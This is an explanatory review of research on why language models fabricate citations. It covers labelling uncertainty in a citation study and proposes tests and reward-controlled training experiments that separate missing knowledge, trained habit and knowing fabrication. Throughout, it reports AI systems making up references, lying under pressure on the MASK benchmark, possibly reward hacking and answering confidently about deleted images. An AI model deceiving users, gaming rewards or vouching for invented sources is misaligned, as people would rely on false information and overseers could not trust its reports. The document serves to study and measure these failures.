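Naboulsi had to decide whether each of 40,840 citations was real. Database searches matched his judgment on only 46% of a small sample, so he had a language model with web search re-examine the 31,980 citations that the databases had not confirmed. In a later sample of 150, the model was correct in 48 of the 60 cases where it labeled a citation fabricated. Most of its errors were real works labeled as fabricated.

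The databases also confirmed some fabricated citations as real. Naboulsi found that 8 of 20 confirmed citations were fabricated, so he had the judge re-examine 6,852 more. When the prompt asks for citations, the fabrication rate in post-trained models rises from 34.2% to 73.7% with this correction and from 31.7% to 57.2% without it. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the labelling.

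The judge also became more likely to label citations fabricated as the work went on. It labelled 37% of the first 16,500 fabricated, then 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the rest, although the mix of citations was almost the same throughout. For a while it also made fewer searches, but the higher rate persisted after its searching returned to normal, and Naboulsi never found the cause.

This drift probably did not cause the rise across training stages, because he found no sign that it affected some stages more than others. The evidence is less clear for the prompts. One test showed no difference between them, but another did, mostly for the prompt that favored uncertainty, so the exact size of the fall to 8.2% is uncertain.

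Naboulsi assigned all the human labels himself, and he could not see the judge's verdicts when he did. Nobody else labelled the same citations, so there is no way to know how often another expert would have disagreed. Legal citations are a particular concern because the judge could not search the court database and may have accepted a real case name attached to the wrong volume and page.

These errors make the percentages uncertain, but they are very unlikely to have produced the main contrasts. Post-trained models gave several times as many answers with fabricated citations as the original base models did, and asking for citations sharply increased the number. Naboulsi tested no reasoning or frontier models, so it remains unclear whether current reasoning models behave the same way.

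### The experiment that would settle it

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training. Two studies have each done part of that experiment. Sahoo and Shenk rewarded citations without checking them but did not measure how many were fabricated. Goyal rewarded references that existed and reduced fabrication modestly, but did not train a comparison copy of the model to cite without checks, and also penalised answers that cited nothing.

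In a complete version, researchers would train several copies of one model on the same questions. They would reward one copy for every citation, another only for citations that a database confirms, and a third for none. Every copy would receive the same reward for following other instructions, and the training should never penalize a copy for honestly saying it could recall no source. The researchers would then give each copy Naboulsi's questions with all four prompts. If the copies followed instructions equally well but the one rewarded for every citation fabricated more, a general tendency to comply could not explain the difference.

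Since most of the rise appeared during supervised fine-tuning, the researchers would also have to vary the example answers before applying any reward. Some copies of the model could be trained on answers with many citations, and others on the same answers with the citations removed. If this change alone produced most of the difference in fabrication, the fabrication would have come mainly from imitation, and later rewards would only have strengthened it.

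## Tests that can tell the explanations apart

Any false output considered in isolation can fit more than one explanation, as Naboulsi's results did. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that tells a user, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." The model may lack better information, it may have learned that agreeing with users earns reward, or it may have an objective that the user's false belief would serve. The sentence would be the same in each case, so researchers have to change the situation and see how the model's behaviour responds.

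### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions of each explanation taken alone. Under "missing knowledge", the model can't recall a source and can't tell that it is guessing. Under "trained habit", training examples or rewards have taught it to supply a reference regardless of what it recalls. Under "knowing fabrication", it has usable information that the reference is false or unsupported.

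| Test | Missing knowledge | Trained habit | Knowing fabrication | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the source or a search tool | Fabrication nearly stops | Fabrication falls, but the model still pads its list when too few sources fit | Same as for a habit | The tool may also prompt the model to check its answer |
| Permit abstention | Little change | Fabrication falls if the instruction overrides the habit | Fabrication falls, and real references mostly remain | The model may abstain on everything because the prompt invites it to |
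| State a penalty for errors | Little change, or false and real references fall together | Little change unless training included stated penalties | False references fall as the penalty rises, and real ones mostly remain | The warning may trigger a check that the model does not normally make |
| Ask in a fresh session whether the reference is real | The model doubts false and real references equally | No clear prediction | The model doubts false references much more | Judging a finished title is easier than recalling one |
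| Resample the answer | Invented titles change between runs | Titles change, but the list stays as long | No clear prediction | A model can repeat a confident mistake |
| Read internal activations | No signal beyond the difficulty of the question | No clear prediction | A signal is present during writing, and altering it changes the answer | The probe may respond to wording or difficulty |
| Make the task impossible | The model admits the problem if it can detect what is missing | The model answers anyway | The model answers anyway, but admits the problem when asked separately | The model may not notice that anything is missing |
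| Change the reward in training | No change if the model learns nothing new | Fabrication follows the reward | Fabrication follows the reward, and the model can still identify its inventions | Training may also change what the model knows or can detect |

Behaviour alone rarely distinguishes habit from knowing fabrication, because the two differ mainly in what information the model could use. Yu and colleagues argue that a strategic explanation needs evidence both from changing the model's incentives and from testing what information it can access.

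### A worked diagnosis

Suppose researchers ask a model for 100 obscure references, one at a time, and 60 of its answers are fabricated. In a fresh session, they show the model each reference and ask whether it is real. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Model doubts it | Model accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Real | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

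The model doubts 45 of the 60 fabricated references, a hit rate of 75%, and 10 of the 40 real ones, a false-alarm rate of 25%.

Some of the 45 hits may be luck, since the model also doubts a quarter of the real references. Suppose it recognises a share d of the fabrications and doubts the others as often as it doubts real references. Then

d + 0.25 · (1 − d) = 0.75

and d is two-thirds. By this estimate, about 40 of the 60 fabrications were detectable, another five drew a doubt by chance, and 15 escaped. The estimate would be too low if the model doubted real references for reasons that don't apply to fabricated ones, such as an unusual title.

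The model could use this ability to delete every reference it flags as false, which would remove 45 false references and 10 real ones. If a real reference earns one point and a false one earns no points, the deletions lower its score from 40 to 30. They raise the score only if each false reference subtracts more than 10/45 of a point, or about 0.22. Training that doesn't penalise false references would therefore favour keeping all 100, even though the model can detect most of its fabrications.

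Such a model did not necessarily fabricate the reference knowingly. In the fresh session, it is given a complete reference and asked whether it exists, but it had neither the reference nor the question when it began to write. It may start to doubt the reference only when it reads the title. Under the labelling rules in the study *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a contradiction alone is likewise insufficient evidence of deception, and judges must compare an answer with the model's settled reasoning, not with every tentative thought.

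The researchers could next repeat the 100 requests and tell the model that a false reference is worse than none. If the model then abstains on 42 of the 60 requests that previously led to fabrications, but on only 8 of the 40 that led to real references, it can evidently use its uncertainty to decide when to answer. If it abstains on half of each group, it has only become more cautious in general.

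Even the selective result does not show that the model knew the source was fabricated when it first cited it, because the warning may have triggered a check that the model had not made before. To show that it knew, the researchers would need to find the signal in activations from the original run, preferably before the model started writing the title. They would also need to show that strengthening or removing the signal changes whether the model abstains.

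### Scores that separate errors from abstentions

Most existing evaluations cover only part of this procedure. SimpleQA and its successors sort answers into right, wrong and not attempted, which separates a model's accuracy from how often it guesses. AA-Omniscience also subtracts wrong answers from right ones. If c is the share of all questions a model answers correctly and w the share it answers wrongly, its net score is 100 · (c − w) and its hallucination rate, as before, is w/(1 − c).

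On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score (67) and the highest accuracy (79%). It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong and abstained or answered only partly on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate works out at about 57%.

Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2, at different effort settings, takes the top three places for net score. The third-place score is 64, so neither Gemini model can have scored higher than that. Their accuracy is therefore at most about 65%, and they gave no full answer to at least a third of the questions. A user who wants as many right answers as possible would prefer Claude, and one who must avoid errors might prefer Gemini.

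A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The rate also depends on accuracy. A model that is wrong on 12% of all questions has a rate of 57% if it is right on 79%, but only 20% if it is right on 40%. The questions that the more accurate model doesn't get right are also harder, and it may have more difficulty recognising a mistake on them.

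We can't tell from these scores whether Claude could have detected the errors in the 12% of answers it got wrong. To find out, evaluators would have to question it about each answer in a fresh session, as in the worked example.

### Comparing statements with beliefs

*The MASK Benchmark* compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). One prompt pressures the model to state something false, for example by giving it a role in which the truth is inconvenient. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

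Suppose the correct figure is 11.4%. A model that consistently answers 9% to the neutral questions and also states 9% under pressure is wrong but honest. If it consistently answers 11.4% to the neutral questions but states 5% under pressure, it is lying, because it knows the correct figure. If its neutral answers disagree with each other, the researchers record that it has no belief and do not count its statement under pressure as a lie.

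The published lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lied in 42.9% of cases, compared with 53.5% for DeepSeek-V3, so training for reasoning need not make a model less honest. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Part of that fall may be an artefact of the scoring, because smaller models more often had no consistent belief, and without one, no statement could count as a lie.

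The researchers also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answers had been lies. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases, which is reasonably good evidence that MASK detects falsehoods that a model can recognise as false. The models are now old, but the behaviour persists. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to state something it knows is untrue when a system prompt tells it to and it expects little harm.

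One of the six prompt types in MASK tests whether a model invents or manipulates statistics, according to a summary in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). Of the six, this is the closest to fabricating a reference. But people who ask for references don't usually pressure the model to lie, so a high lie rate on MASK doesn't imply that ordinary fabricated citations are lies.

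MASK would also miss many cases of knowing fabrication. A model rarely has a settled belief about a paper it has just made up, so its answers would often contradict each other and MASK would record no belief. But the model might still have had information it could use to tell that it was guessing. A version of MASK for citations would need to ask the model whether it remembers the paper or is guessing, as well as whether the paper exists.

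### Questions about deleted images

Researchers can remove information from a model's prompt more easily than they can establish what the model remembers. OpenAI deleted all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

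Missing knowledge can't explain o3's answers, but a different capability limit might, since the model may not have noticed that the chart mentioned in the question was missing. To test this, researchers could send the same prompt in a fresh session and ask only whether an image is attached. If o3 could answer that correctly, it had the information it needed to decline.

The *GPT-5 System Card* gives results for two other tests on which a model should sometimes abstain. The AbstentionBench failure rates below measure how often a model did not abstain when it should have. The SimpleQA failure rates measure how often a model answered incorrectly without web access.

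| Test | What the model lacks | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted images | An image the question refers to | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench | A necessary detail, a true premise or a known answer | 56% | 47% |
| SimpleQA | A fact it has not retained | 46% | 40% |

The improvement is by far the largest where the gap is easiest to see. OpenAI's training on impossible tasks may have taught GPT-5 Thinking to admit gaps but left it poor at detecting gaps in its own memory. Alternatively, the training may have included prompts with missing images and so resembled the first test more than the others.

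GPT-5 Thinking left about 5% of SimpleQA questions unanswered, while the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%. A larger model is unlikely to be so much worse at recognising what it doesn't know, so poor detection is probably not the whole explanation. The two models probably also differ in how readily they act on their doubts.

### Testing reasoning against priors

A model can also give a wrong answer even when it has all the facts it needs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether familiar associations can override a condition in the question. One example asks for a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as choices. The mention of relativity suggests Einstein, even though the condition rules him out.

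The researchers account for such errors with a model of competing paths, where a path joins a cue in the question to something the model has learned about it. If π_s is how often the misleading path occurred in the training data and π* is how often the correct one did, then

P(misleading answer)/P(correct answer) ≳ (π_s/π*) · (q_s/q*)

where q_s and q* are the probabilities that each path, once chosen, produces its own answer. If the misleading path was nine times as common and both paths are equally reliable, the model favours the wrong answer by about nine to one. The derivation assumes that the rest of the question doesn't change the relative weight of the two paths. That assumption does most of the work, since a model that used the condition properly would shift weight to the correct path. The formula therefore describes what happens when a model ignores the condition, but doesn't show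 how often that occurs.

To measure this, the researchers wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes both scientists about equally well and adds one fact that rules one out. The models had no search tool and had to choose a name. The researchers also asked two separate questions to check whether each model could recall the relevant fact about each scientist.

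| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Wrong when it knew both facts | Wrong when it did not know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.1% |
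| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.2% | 2.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.3% | 37.2% |

Depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both separate questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the cases where it chose wrongly. It had missed both in at most 5.5%. When the researchers put full profiles of both scientists in the prompt, the error rate fell to zero in six of the eight settings and was at most 3.4% in the other two. The models' answers to the separate questions show that they often already had the facts. Supplying a source can therefore correct a failure to use knowledge as well as a lack of it, so the drop in errors alone does not show which of the two caused them.

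For Claude, more reasoning reduced the error rate by 86% where the model knew both facts, but by only 27% where it didn't. This fits the view that reasoning mainly helps a model apply what it has learned. More reasoning helped GPT-5.2 only slightly and Gemini not at all, so the pattern is not general. Gemini also helped write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the others.

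Hu and colleagues suspect that specific associations, such as one between a scientist and an award, mislead the models. Fame alone does not seem to explain the errors, since models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. At the high setting, for example, GPT-5.2 chose wrongly in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the rest. The researchers could not check how often the suspected associations occur in the companies' training data, so the role of frequency remains a hypothesis.

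Resampling would catch few of these errors. On Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance, because the model often gave wrong answers with high confidence. A checker that compared the answers with both scientists' full profiles reached 0.99.

The same pattern appeared when the models didn't need to recall anything. They answered 500 everyday questions by choosing between two actions, and the prompt contained everything they needed to know. One question was whether to tow a trailer to an inspection or walk there without it. The error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning.

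These results add a possibility missing from the earlier table, that a model can have a fact and fail to apply it even without a reward for guessing or any information that its answer is wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku's misattribution of a famous paper to Andrej Karpathy might be such an error. The study doesn't cover open-ended fabrication or abstention, so we can't tell from it how many invented references have the same cause.

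### A study that could settle the question

No evaluation so far combines known gaps in knowledge, controlled rewards and a test of what the model can detect. A decisive study would start with one base model and an invented literature of, say, 3,000 papers with randomly assigned titles, authors and journals. Further training would include 1,000 of the papers many times, another 1,000 only a few times, and the rest not at all. Naboulsi had to use citation counts to estimate which works a model could recall. With invented papers, researchers would know what each model had been shown, and recall tests would establish what it had retained.

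The researchers would then train all copies of the model on the same examples, some of which answer and some of which abstain, so that every copy sometimes abstains and a reward can strengthen that behavior. They would then train the copies with different rewards.

| Copy | Correct reference | False reference | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Binary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalised | 1 | −1 | 0 |
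| Control | No reward for citations | No reward for citations | No reward for citations |

The control copy would train for as long as the others, on unrelated tasks. Each version would need several runs, since a single run can turn out unusually well or badly. The training requests would concern different papers from those in the final test, so that no copy could learn the missing references beforehand.

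At regular intervals, the researchers would measure four things for each group of papers:

- how many references the model can pick out from a list of alternatives, to check that all copies still know the same papers;
- how often it gives a correct reference, gives a false one or abstains, with and without a stated penalty;
- its hit and false-alarm rates when it judges its own references in a fresh session;
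- whether a probe, fitted before the rewards were introduced, can predict a fabrication before the model starts writing the title.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the control copy invents a reference for 50% of requests on the papers left out of training, the unchecked copy for 90% and the penalised copy for 20%. If all three recognise the same papers in the recall test, the unchecked reward has raised the fabrication rate by 40 percentage points. The remaining 20% in the penalised copy would be the best candidate for a pure capability limit, provided that the copy also does not flag those references as doubtful in a fresh session.

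The researchers would then have to find out whether the unchecked copy knew it was making up the extra references. They would have good evidence that it did if it still expressed doubt about the references in a fresh session, left them out when the prompt stated a penalty, and had a signal in its activations, before it wrote them, that affected whether it abstained. If both the doubts and the signal had disappeared, the reward would have taught the model a habit of fabricating and weakened its ability to notice when it was doing so. If only the stated doubts had disappeared, the model might have learned to vouch for references it had made up, so the researchers would need to probe its activations as well as question it in a fresh session.

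A single set of percentages probably couldn't describe how much each explanation contributes. Rewarding unchecked references should matter little when the model knows a paper well and a great deal when it half remembers it. Bottman and Oblomkov likewise found in their experiments that the effect of a reward depends on the model's skill. Researchers would therefore have to report the results separately for each combination of reward and knowledge.

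To test the role of reasoning, the researchers would train each version both with and without a chain of thought. Yu and colleagues propose a standard for such comparisons. If ΔR is the change in reasoning ability and ΔF is the change in factual reliability, training has traded one for the other only if

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest changes that matter, which the researchers fix in advance. Both models must start from the same base and differ only in the training under study. Among the 58 sources that Yu and colleagues examined, none established such a trade-off under these conditions.
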